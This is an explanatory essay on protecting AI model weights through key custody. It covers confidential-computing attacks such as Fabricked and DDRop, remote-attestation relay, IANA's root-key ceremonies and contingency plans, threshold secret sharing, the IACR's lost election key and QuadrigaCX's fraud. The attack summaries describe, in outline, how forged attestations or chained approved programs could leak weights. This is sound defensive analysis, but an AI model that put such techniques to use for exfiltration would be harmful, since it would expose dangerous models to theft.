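A laboratory that uses confidential computing trusts the makers of its processors instead of the administrators of its machines. It usually has to trust two makers because NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on a protected virtual machine from Intel or AMD, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. A flaw in either maker's product can expose the model.

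Researchers found several such flaws in 2025 and 2026. A team at ETH Zurich reported one to AMD in August 2025 and published it as Fabricked in April 2026. Malicious firmware on the host could disrupt the setup of AMD's memory protection while the machine reported that nothing was wrong. The host could then read and change protected memory, or forge attestations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack needed no physical access and worked every time. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates in its advisory. In September 2026, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same AMD technology, with the same consequences.

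Another attack published that month does require physical access. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory and discards some writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The researchers could take control of a protected machine and forge its attestations on Intel's technology, but the effect on AMD's was more limited.

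The DDRop attack on Intel and AMD confidential computing uses a board that costs under $200. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to install the board. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is possible. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but said that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat models.

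Remote attestation is meant to show a client that it has reached a genuine protected environment, but an attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine without the client's knowledge. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A valid attestation therefore doesn't establish where the machine receiving the model weights is or who has it.

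Forged attestations are the most serious of these problems for key custody. If an attacker can forge one, the key service sends the key to a machine the attacker controls, even if the laboratory has carefully separated signing from policy editing. The platform operator is best placed to do this, because it controls the firmware and the building. These attacks therefore give the administrator back much of the power that confidential computing was supposed to take away.

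Firmware updates help only if the release policy requires them. When AMD fixes a flaw, the custodian has to stop accepting the old firmware, or machines still running it can get the key. If the custodian does this before the administrators finish updating, running copies of the model continue but some machines will fail to restart, so the two sides have to agree on a date.

In a laboratory's own data centre, locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone would make a physical attack much harder. NVIDIA's main use case lacks these protections because the customer owns the building and can take a server apart without being hurried. The design should work well against a curious administrator or an outsider with the administrator's stolen password, but it looks inadequate against a determined customer or a state that can reach the customer's machines. A laboratory that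 would accept the commercial loss if its model were stolen might reasonably use the design, but it isn't yet a good way to distribute a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

### What current AI chips still lack

Thiergart and colleagues name three gaps between current AI chips and what their SL5 draft requires. One is that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify code, whereas the draft requires the AI chip to refuse access by itself. Another is that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

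The third concerns permitted operations. Even if a chip runs only approved programs, an attacker could extract data by running several of them in an order nobody anticipated. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. It is a problem for the person who signs code, because reviewing each program separately won't reveal what the programs can do together.

One possible solution the draft mentions is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that lets the AI chip control its own memory and attest to the order of its tasks, so the laboratory doesn't have to trust the main processor. The other is to merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. Laboratories could start on the second solution without waiting for chip makers, though it may make their software more complicated.

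### How far protection extends to training

Serving is the easier task to protect because the program and the weights rarely change. The protection also appears to slow serving only slightly. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from the Stanford group Hazy Research, reported less than 1% extra delay for a model with about 32 billion parameters and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The system tested was an unaudited research prototype, and frontier models are much larger.

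Training needs many chips that constantly exchange data, so the links between them need protection too. Available hardware is moving in this direction. An NVIDIA driver release describes a mode for its B200 chip that allows one GPU per protected virtual machine. The cloud provider Verda lists protected machines with several B200s. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims near-normal speed across a whole 72-GPU rack of its newer Vera Rubin system.

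Fine-tuning a model that fits on one of these systems therefore looks feasible, and NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists it as a use. A frontier training run is harder to protect because it uses thousands of chips in many racks, and protection within each rack would not cover the traffic between them. The claims about speed come from the company that sells the hardware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded training from their design but named two options for models that need SL4 or SL5. A laboratory can train on ordinary machines with strong security, encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy every unencrypted copy. Alternatively, it can train the model in a protected environment, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights.

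The first option is available today, but the laboratory has to trust its administrators for the months that training takes. It also has to find and delete every unencrypted copy, including the intermediate versions saved during training. Someone who didn't run the training should confirm the deletion, since one forgotten backup would expose the model even if every serving machine were protected.

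The main difficulty with the second option is that it delays research in the same way as SL5's rule on signed code, and better chips would not remove that delay. If the release policy lists exact hashes, every change to the training code needs a new approval, but if the approved image accepts any script, a script can copy the weights. A laboratory could reduce both problems by letting researchers change settings and data freely, requiring review for new code, and restricting what can leave the protected machines.

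## The internet's root key: seven officers, seven recovery holders and a written plan for absence

Even with confidential computing, someone still controls which software may have a key. The large AI laboratories have not published who these people are or what happens when they are away. The organisation that manages the internet's root key has published both, and its rules are probably the best-documented public example of key custody.

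The root key belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a public file that lists the servers responsible for .com, .org and every other top-level domain. A set of standards called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that software can check that nobody altered an answer in transit. Each level signs records that confirm the keys of the level below, and every check starts from the single root key. Someone who stole that key could sign false keys for the root zone and, if they could also intercept people's traffic, send those people to impostor sites whose addresses passed the check.

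ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates this top key, known as the key signing key (KSK) or root key, which signs only a short list of other keys. The US company Verisign operates the zone signing key, which signs all the other records in the root zone (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023). Duties are first separated between these two organisations, because nobody who helps to control one key may help to control the other.

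ICANN carries out its role through the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a practice statement for each key and 16 supporting documents, which a committee reviews every year. IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs from each ceremony at which it uses the key, and broadcasts the ceremonies online.

### Six roles, one to a person

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) names six main trusted roles and allows each person to hold only one. The root key is kept at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The table shows what each role holds, based mostly on IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), which IANA has since updated.

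| Role | What the person holds | How many | Limit on acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | A guard key that every deposit box needs in addition to its own key | At least two per site | Cannot enter the ceremony room or safe room without an internal witness |
| Internal witness | Nothing; confirms that the ceremony followed the procedure | At least two per site | Cannot enter those rooms alone |
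| Safe controller | The combination of one safe: either the equipment safe, with the HSMs, or the credentials safe, with the deposit boxes | Two per safe at each site | Needs an escort to reach the safe |
| System administrator | Codes for programming the door and alarm systems | At least two per site | Needs an escort in the safe room |
| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box, which contains a credential for the HSM | Seven per site | Needs an escort everywhere |
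| Recovery key share holder | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | Seven in total | Needs an escort everywhere |

The officers and recovery holders come from the internet's technical community and may not be affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA. Officers and safe controllers may each serve only one site, while administrators and internal witnesses may serve both. Auditors may not have any role in controlling either key.

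The system administrator's job is the closest to that of a laboratory's infrastructure administrator, and IANA sensibly limits it. The administrator can reprogram the alarms but can't enter the safe room without two colleagues from other roles. The people who can enter the room can't open the safes, and the people who know the safe combinations can't open the deposit boxes.

Reaching and activating an HSM takes at least seven people in four roles: an administrator, a witness, a controller for each safe and three officers. IANA chose its combinations of people so that, if 5% of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a colluding group would be below one in a million. A rough calculation supports this. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. With two people available for each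 of the other four positions, the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 9.75% per position. Multiplying these chances gives 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴, or about one in three million.

The assumption of independence is weak because the staff roles answer to the same organisation, so a corrupt manager might be able to recruit or pressure several people at once. If all four staff positions failed together, only the officers would remain as a safeguard, and the chance would rise to about one in 270. This is a good reason to choose officers from outside the organisation. Seven custodians from one department of a laboratory would provide much less protection than seven independent custodians.

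### A signing ceremony

The root key does its ordinary work four times a year. A signing ceremony runs roughly as follows.

1. Verisign sends a key signing request, a file that contains the public keys it plans to use in the coming quarter. IANA staff calculate the file's hash and check it with Verisign by telephone or another separate channel.
2. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together and escort the safe controllers in. One controller opens the equipment safe and another opens the credentials safe.
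3. Each officer opens a deposit box, using their own key and the administrator's guard key, and takes out a smartcard in a sealed, numbered bag that shows any tampering.
4. The administrator sets the clock of the signing computer by hand, because the computer has no network connection.
5. The participants insert three officers' cards into the HSM, one at a time, and enter the PIN. Any three of the seven will do.
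6. The administrator loads Verisign's request from portable media. Either the computer confirms that the request follows from Verisign's previous one, or a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the hash aloud.
7. The HSM signs the keys, and the administrator exports the result for Verisign.
8. The participants deactivate the HSM, seal the equipment and cards in bags, and return everything to the safes before anyone leaves.

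IANA prefers to deactivate the HSM with cards that were not used to activate it. The officers suggested this to check whether their other cards still work. It takes almost no extra effort and makes a faulty card more likely to turn up in a routine ceremony than in an emergency.

Each ceremony produces enough signatures to cover a quarter. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a set of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. Verisign can then publish the root zone all quarter without needing the officers again. The ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins, which leaves time to recover if it goes wrong.

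### A PIN that anyone can read

The PIN is 11223344. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) prints it and requires it for all the smartcards.

IANA has a reason for not keeping the PIN secret. A secret PIN would offer some protection if a thief took the cards, but an officer who forgot it would be as much of a problem as one who missed the flight. IANA relies instead on control of the cards themselves. The officers take home only a metal key, never the cards.

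Cryptography therefore does not stop IANA's own staff from using the root key without the officers. Staff who could open both safes and force three deposit boxes would have the HSM, the cards and the PIN. The obstacles are steel, alarms, cameras and a rule that nobody works in the safe room alone. Staff would also struggle to explain the damaged boxes and broken seals to officers at the next ceremony. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* makes it part of an officer's job to witness the ceremony and tell the wider community whether it went properly.

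So the rule that three of seven officers must take part is weaker than it first appears, but the same route that a dishonest group could take lets honest staff hold a ceremony when the officers can't attend. A laboratory could instead have its custodians keep their cards elsewhere, with secret PINs. That would protect better against its own staff, but it would be much harder to recover from lost cards and forgotten PINs.

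### Splitting the backup key

The officers can activate only a working HSM, so IANA keeps encrypted copies of the root key at both sites in case every HSM fails. It has split the key that encrypts these copies into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Each recovery holder keeps one share on a smartcard in a bank deposit box or somewhere similarly secure.

Unlike an officer, a recovery holder keeps part of the secret away from IANA's sites, so nobody can obtain the shares by drilling boxes there. All seven recovery holders together could rebuild the backup's encryption key, but they could not recover the root key without the encrypted copy in IANA's safes. Envelope encryption separates a wrapping key from an encrypted file in the same way.

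IANA specifies a threshold scheme but does not name the mathematical method. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The person dividing the secret picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

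- first holder: 7 + 3 × 1 = 10
- second holder: 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11
- third holder: 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11

Now the first and third holders want to recover the secret from their points, (1, 10) and (3, 5). The slope is the change in height divided by the change in x, or (5 − 10) / (3 − 1) = −5 / 2. Modulo 11, −5 is the same as 6, so the slope is 6 / 2 = 3. They then step back from x = 1 to x = 0 and get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

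The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 with a slope of 10 would produce the same share, and so would a secret of 1 with a slope of 9. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. Without the modulus, a holder who knew that the slope was a positive whole number could tell from a share of 10 that the secret was below 10.

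For five of seven, a curve with more bends replaces the line:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ (mod p)

Here, s is the secret, p is a very large prime and the four a's are random. The holders receive f(1) to f(7). Any five points determine the curve, and therefore s, while four points fit every possible secret equally well.

The machine that combines the shares holds the whole secret, so IANA combines them inside an HSM. If a dishonest person combined them on an ordinary laptop, they could keep a copy of the secret, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it.

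IANA needs officers every quarter, so their threshold lets it proceed with four of the seven missing. It may never need the recovery holders, so it can require five of the seven, but the loss of three shares would make the backup useless. That risk depends on how often individual holders lose their shares and whether they tend to lose them together.

IANA requires one recovery procedure for the permanent loss of two to four shares and another for more than four. It doesn't explain the boundary, but a plausible reason is that anyone who found five lost shares could rebuild the encryption key. Losing up to four threatens only the backup's availability, and as long as the HSMs still work, IANA can issue a new set with all seven holders present.

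### Keeping the list of people current

People in trusted roles move, change jobs, lose things and die, so a threshold that looked safe at first can become unsafe without anyone noticing. IANA has several routines to prevent this.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) requires a background check before anyone takes a trusted role and at least every five years afterwards. The checks cover criminal history, references and financial records, as far as the law in the person's country allows. The five-year interval is much longer than the six months in RAND's SL3 or the 13 months in the SL5 draft. IANA can probably tolerate this because no officer or recovery holder can do much alone.

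A manager reviews the assignments of administrators, witnesses and safe controllers every year. Replacing a safe controller also requires changing the safe's combination, because the departing person still knows the old one.

Recovery holders must also prove once a year that they still have their shares. This is the most useful routine for a laboratory to copy, because nothing else would reveal a missing share until someone needed it. The yearly check presumably doesn't show that the card inside the sealed bag still works. IANA partly covers that risk by exporting two sets of shares and giving each holder one share from each.

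If a recovery holder disappears, IANA tries to reach them and their emergency contact. If the share comes back, staff inspect its bag in a secure room. A share with an intact seal can go to a new holder, but if IANA can't tell whether someone has tampered with the bag, it should treat the share as compromised.

None of the outside officers or recovery holders is bound by contract to do the job, according to IANA's 2022 procedure. That keeps them independent, but it also means IANA can't compel anyone to turn up, so it needs a plan for absence.

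### When the officers can't attend

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what to do when too few officers can attend but at least one site is usable. The measures become more drastic as time runs out.

1. Reschedule. If the existing signatures will last long enough, IANA picks another date. It already holds the day after each ceremony in reserve, and IANA expects officers to be able to travel to an emergency ceremony about 48 to 72 hours after announcing it.
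2. Have the keys couriered. Officers who cannot travel send their deposit-box keys in tamper-evident packaging, with a signed record of who handled them.
3. Drill the boxes. If there is no time for that, staff force the deposit boxes open, film the work and sign statements about what they did.
4. Sign ahead. If IANA expects a long disruption, it holds one ceremony while it still can and produces signatures for several quarters.

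Rescheduling keeps every control in place. An officer who sends a key still consents to the ceremony but can't witness it in person. Drilling the boxes open removes both the officer's consent and presence, with only the film and the written statements to replace them. IANA's rules allow such departures only as far as the signing requires, with management's consent and a written record. Once enough officers can attend again, they hold an extra ceremony, sign again and receive new keys to the boxes.

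Signing ahead, by contrast, uses the officers' authority before the absence begins. Normally no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. For a long disruption, IANA can sign further ahead, but it keeps the extra signatures and releases them to Verisign only when they come within the limit. Executives of both organisations must agree to this.

Signing ahead is limited because each advance signature authenticates a key that Verisign will use later, and the signature would stay valid even if someone stole that key in the meantime. IANA therefore treats unreleased signatures as confidential, keeps paper copies in sealed bags and encrypts digital ones. Signing ahead moves some of the trust from the officers to whoever guards the stored signatures.

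### Missing recovery holders and a lost key

Recovery holders have no part in signing ceremonies, so their absence doesn't delay one. It matters only if every HSM has also failed. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* ranks absent officers or recovery holders as a medium-level incident and a lost or compromised key as a high-level one.

If all the HSMs fail, five of the seven recovery holders can come to a site, rebuild the encryption key and restore the root key from its backup, which internet users would not notice. If the holders or the backup are unavailable, IANA has to create a new root key and publish it. It can do this elsewhere if neither of its sites is usable.

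In the worst case, IANA discovers the loss at the ceremony where it needs the key. Verisign then still has signatures for at least 33 days. IANA has 48 hours to publish a new key, and network operators get at least 30 days to install it. That adds up to 32 days, one fewer than the signatures last. After that, any server that checks DNSSEC signatures and lacks the new key would stop working, so the loss would be very visible to some users.

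A stolen key has to be replaced even if all the officers are present and every HSM works, because a backup would restore the same key the thief has. An incident team therefore has to establish early whether a key is inaccessible, destroyed or stolen, since the remedy for one could make another worse.

### The failed safe and the pandemic

In February 2020, staff preparing for a ceremony in El Segundo found that one of the safes would not open. A locksmith drilled it, and the ceremony took place a few days late. The officers were available, but redundant officers cannot make up for a failed lock. The delay did no harm because Verisign still had signatures to use, which left time to fix the problem. Under IANA's later procedure, if a safe's combination is lost, staff force the safe open, check its contents and repair or replace the lock, with the administrator in charge and an internal witness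 present.

The pandemic kept outside representatives from travelling in 2020, according to ICANN's June 2026 slides for NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. For the ceremony that April, officers sent their deposit-box keys by courier and a small group of staff used them to open the boxes, so IANA didn't have to drill them. The HSM then signed ahead for three quarters instead of one.

This was a success, but the written plan was very new. IANA's change log dates both the scenario for a longer signing period and the general rule permitting departures from normal controls in a disaster to 7 April 2020, the same month as the ceremony. IANA already had a disaster procedure, but had to extend it during the disaster. The committee that approves such changes consists of people from ICANN and its affiliate, so the outside officers had no formal vote on a plan that reduced their role. I don't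 think this was improper, given how little time there was, but it's a good argument for settling the rules for a long absence beforehand, when the people whose powers they suspend can still object.

Signing ahead kept only routine work going. ICANN had been preparing to replace the root key in 2021, but the travel restrictions halted that work for two years. Face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022. ICANN generated a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSM model was reaching the end of its life. It generated another in 2024.

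### Ceremonies and a new key in 2026

The ceremonies have run on a regular schedule in 2026. The gaps in the last column are calculated from the dates.

| Ceremony | Date and site | Signed for | Other work | Days before the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 February, El Segundo | April to June | Introduced a backup HSM | 49 |
| 61 | 30 April, Culpeper | July to September | Destroyed two HSMs | 62 |
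| 62 | 12 August, El Segundo | October to December | Destroyed two HSMs | 50 |

These details come from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60*, *Root KSK Ceremony 61* and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (all 2026). IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists ceremony 63 for 12 November. Each time, IANA has left at least 16 days more than the required 33, so it could have postponed any of these ceremonies by two weeks without breaking its own rule. Spare time like this is probably the protection against absence with the fewest drawbacks, since it needs no extra people and weakens no control.

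Replacing the root key has taken much longer. ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025 so that servers could start trusting it well before it was used to sign anything. The new key was due to start signing on 11 October 2026, and ICANN plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to its slides for DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers. Shortly before the changeover, Wessels and Arends (2026) reported in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the process had gone smoothly. Wessels works for Verisign and Arends for ICANN, so this is the operators' own assessment.

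CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) describes only the second replacement of the root key since the root zone was first signed in 2010. The first was due in October 2017 but was delayed by a year. The key that took over in 2018 was due to stay in use for eight years, although the practice statement plans for replacement after five. ICANN now intends to change the key every three years, which should make an emergency replacement less risky because network operators will have had more practice.

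### Why weights are a harder case

IANA needs its officers four times a year, but a laboratory could not bring in three outsiders each time a serving machine starts. IANA's methods are much better suited to rare decisions about a wrapping key, such as changing who controls it or restoring it from a backup, than to the key's everyday use.

IANA can also replace the root key if it is lost, and most of the work would be getting everyone to trust the new one. It can therefore accept that its recovery threshold might fail in an extreme case. The same failure could cause a laboratory to lose its model, because a new wrapping key would not decrypt its old files.

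Finally, the root key protects no secret data, since anyone may read the root zone. Its theft would be serious, but the thief could forge signatures only until IANA revoked the key, whereas nobody can revoke a copied model. Drilling the boxes is a reasonable last resort for IANA, but at a laboratory the same shortcut could let the people doing the drilling take the model.

Signing ahead doesn't transfer well to model weights either. IANA can give Verisign three months of signatures and lock the key away again, because the signatures don't reveal the key. Decryption has no equivalent, because if a machine must be able to load the weights next month without the custodians, then the machine or a service it can reach must be able to decrypt them without the custodians too.

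## Two failures of key custody: a cryptographers' election and QuadrigaCX

IANA's recovery holders can lose two of their seven shares and still rebuild the key that encrypts the backups. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs leading academic conferences on cryptography, by contrast needed all three of its key holders to count the votes in its 2025 election. One of them lost a key, and the IACR had to hold the election again. Investigators found that fraud had emptied QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2019, while one man controlled everything, although its collapse is more famous than the IACR election as a story of lost keys.

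### An election that nobody could count

The vote was to fill three director and four officer posts, according to the IACR's election notice (2025). Members voted online from 17 October to 16 November through Helios, an open-source system that encrypts ballots and adds them up without decrypting them. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and each held their own private key.

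Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, reproduced the announcement that followed on a cryptography mailing list. According to the announcement, one trustee had "irretrievably lost their private key", so it was technically impossible to obtain or verify the result. It called the loss an honest human mistake but did not describe the mistake. In an informal remark on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), one speaker attributed it to a lost USB key or a file on it.

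Helios uses a method called ElGamal encryption, which explains why two trustees could not finish the count. In outline, with g a public number and all arithmetic modulo a very large prime, it works like this for one yes-or-no question:

1. The trustees choose secret numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, and publish g^x₁, g^x₂ and g^x₃.
2. Multiplying the published numbers gives the election's public key, h = g^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). The matching private key is the sum of the three secrets, which nobody ever calculates.
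3. A voter's browser encrypts a vote v (1 for yes, 0 for no) as a pair of numbers, g^r and g^v × h^r, where r is random.
4. Multiplying all the voters' pairs together adds up the exponents. The result is A = g^R and B = g^T × h^R, where T is the number of yes votes and R is the sum of the random numbers.
5. Each trustee raises A to the power of their own secret. The product of the three results is h^R. Dividing B by it leaves g^T, and a computer finds T by trying every possible total.

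If the third trustee's result is missing, the other two can remove only their own parts of the encryption. To remove the third part, they would have to compute x₃ from the published g^x₃, and no publicly known method does that in a practical time for numbers this large. If they could, they could also read everyone's votes without the third trustee, which the design is meant to prevent.

There was no backup of the whole key either, because nobody had ever held all of it. Only the trustee who lost x₃ could have backed it up.

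The IACR's strict rule prevented two trustees acting together from learning the tally early or seeing how individual members voted. heise online's *WTF* suggests the IACR judged collusion a much greater risk than a lockout. However, the podcast's speakers understood that Helios did not support a k-of-n threshold, so the software may have determined the choice. Bernhard, who works on voting systems, was fairly sure that other programmers had added threshold support to their own versions.

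Requiring every trustee to take part also gives each one a veto. Any of the three could have deliberately stopped the count by claiming to have lost a key. Nothing suggests that anyone did so.

The IACR voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the IACR adopted a 2-of-3 threshold for managing the private keys and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost the key, resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

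A threshold scheme such as Shamir's would provide a 2-of-3 rule, but software that requires all three keys can also provide one simply by having each trustee hold two. If the keys are A, B and C, the first trustee holds A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and A. Any two trustees then have all three keys, but no single trustee does. The IACR may have done something like this or changed the software; Turner's account is consistent with either.

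### Weighing loss against compromise

Lowering the threshold makes a lockout less likely but theft more likely. The size of each effect depends on how often holders lose their shares and how often attackers obtain them.

Suppose that n people hold shares and any k of them can decrypt. Each person independently has a probability q of losing their share and a probability c of an attacker obtaining it. The holders are locked out if more than n − k of them lose their shares, and the attacker succeeds by obtaining at least k. The binomial formula gives both chances:

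P(lockout) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), for j from n − k + 1 to n

P(compromise) = Σ C(n, j) × c^j × (1 − c)^(n − j), for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n, and Σ means adding up the terms for every j in the range.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three custodians independently has a 2% chance of losing their share and a 1% chance of having it compromised. A 3-of-3 rule locks everyone out if any share is lost, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. A 2-of-3 rule does so only if two or three shares are lost, which lowers the probability to 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. But it also raises the probability that an attacker gets enough shares to use the key, from 0.01³, or one in a million, to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000.

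| Rule | Chance of a lockout | Chance that an attacker gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one key | 2% | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 1 in a million |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.026% | 2 in a billion |

The IACR's original rule made theft very hard, but on these figures it was almost three times as likely to lock the IACR out as giving the whole key to one person would have been.

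Moving from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3 cuts the chance of a lockout by 5.76 percentage points and raises the chance of a compromise by about 0.03 points. The first change is 194 times the second, so the looser rule is better unless a compromise would do more than 194 times as much harm as a lockout. A professional society could repeat its vote in a month after a lockout, while a compromise might permanently expose how its members voted. Even so, it seems hard to argue that the compromise would be more than 194 times as harmful. A national election wouldn't obviously change the answer, because a compromise would do far more harm there, but so would a lockout that voided the election.

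For model weights, the harm of a lockout relative to theft depends on whether the laboratory has another copy. A laboratory locked out of its only copy could lose the whole training run, but a lockout from one of two copies under separate keys would be a nuisance. Theft does the same harm in both cases, so a laboratory with a good second copy can reasonably set a stricter threshold on each.

Adding key custodians can reduce the risk of both lockout and compromise. A 3-of-5 rule carries less of each risk than a 2-of-3 rule, though the organisation has to find two more trustworthy people and keep track of them.

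The IACR could also have kept its 3-of-3 rule and asked each trustee to store a second copy of their key. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of loss, each trustee has a 0.04% chance of losing both, and the chance that any of the three does is 0.12%, which matches the risk of losing too many keys under the 2-of-3 rule. Extra copies give a thief more targets, but if each copy has a 1% chance of compromise, the chance of a thief getting all three keys is still only about 8 in a million, compared with roughly 300 in a million for getting enough keys under the 2-of-3 rule.

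A second copy is probably worth the small effort as protection against misplaced files, although someone who forgets where one copy is may well have put the other in the same place. It doesn't help if a trustee dies without telling anyone where it is or refuses to take part, but the 2-of-3 rule covers both cases.

### When the holders fail together

All these figures assume that one person's bad luck is independent of another's, which is false whenever a single event can affect several shares.

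Three custodians who keep their shares in one office can lose them to the same fire or burglar. If they travel to a meeting together with the shares in their luggage, one accident or one stolen bag of equipment could have the same effect. Shared software is probably the worst case, because keeping the shares far apart doesn't protect them. If all three custodians store their shares with the same program, one faulty update can destroy all three files, and a flaw that lets an attacker read one share lets the attacker read the others.

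If there is an additional 1% chance of an event that destroys every share, the lockout risk under the 2-of-3 rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, roughly nine times as high. Under the 3-of-3 rule, it rises from 5.9% to 6.8%, a small increase relative to the existing risk.

The effect on theft is the opposite. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a shared flaw exposes all the shares, the attacker's chance under 3 of 3 jumps from one in a million to about one in 1,000. Under 2 of 3 it rises from 0.3 to 1.3 in 1,000. The shared flaw therefore leaves 2 of 3 only about 30% riskier than 3 of 3, when it had been almost 300 times as risky, and 3 of 3 is still far more likely to lock everyone out. So an organisation whose custodians use the same laptops and software gets little extra protection against theft from a high threshold. It would probably do better to vary the equipment before debating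 the threshold.

Key holders' mistakes can also be correlated. The IACR's announcement described the trustees as independent, and each did hold a separate key, but minutes of the October 2025 board meeting (IACR, 2025) list all three as members of the association's board. The minutes also list Abdalla, the replacement trustee, who was then the association's president. IANA, by contrast, bars its outside officers and recovery holders from being affiliated with the organisations that operate the keys. Colleagues on one board are more likely than strangers to trust each other's explanations and to follow the same poor instructions.

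The IACR promised better written instructions, which are a sensible remedy for individual carelessness. But because all three trustees would follow them, an error in the instructions could lead all three to make the same mistake. A rehearsal would expose many such errors. If the trustees had decrypted a dummy ballot just before voting opened, they would have discovered any missing key while they could still generate a new set. To find a key lost later, they would have needed to check again during the month of voting, but new keys could not have opened the ballots already cast.

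A lost share may also be compromised, because someone else may have it. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, the organisation can carry on without it, but an attacker who finds it needs only one more. The remaining holders should therefore use their two shares to move to new keys promptly.

### What emptied QuadrigaCX

In January 2019 the cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX announced that its founder and chief executive, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the previous month. It stopped operating within weeks. It owed more than 76,000 clients C$215 million, of which the bankruptcy trustee recovered or identified C$46 million. Many people concluded that the remaining C$169 million was in wallets (cryptocurrency accounts, each controlled by a private key) that only Cotten could open.

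Staff at the Ontario Securities Commission spent about ten months tracing the money and concluded otherwise. *QuadrigaCX* (2020), their report, attributes most of the shortfall to fraud by Cotten and finds that the exchange had almost no assets left when he died. No court or tribunal has tested the staff's views, since Cotten was dead and the company bankrupt.

The largest part of the loss came from Cotten trading with clients using made-up balances. He opened accounts on his own exchange under false names, mainly "Chris Markay", and typed balances into them. In 2017 he credited the Markay account with C$100 million in a single entry. In one of the report's simplified examples, he credits himself with $1,000 and uses it to buy 10 units of the cryptocurrency Ether from a client at $100 each. The price then falls to $80, and the client asks to withdraw the $1,000. Selling the Ether brings in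 only $800, so Cotten takes the other $200 from the deposit of another client, whose on-screen balance doesn't change.

The table gives the regulator's breakdown of the shortfall. Its last column is an inference about multi-signature wallets, a control that Cotten falsely claimed to have. These wallets need keys from several people before anyone can move their contents.

| Part of the shortfall | C$ million | Would a second wallet key have helped? |
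|---|---|---|
| Cotten's trading on Quadriga with invented balances | 115 | Not at the time of the trades, which changed only the exchange's own records |
| His trading with client assets on three other exchanges | 28 | Yes, if the second holder had checked where the assets were going |
| Living and travel expenses | 2 | Probably not, if the money left through bank accounts |
| Net operating loss | 1 | Mostly not |
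| Unexplained | 23 | Unknown |

Clients permanently lost access to some cryptocurrency because of a coding error, not Cotten's death. The error, in June 2017, locked up more than 67,000 Ether, worth about C$10 million at the time of the regulator's report. The regulator's staff include this loss in the operating loss, where the exchange's revenue almost offsets it.

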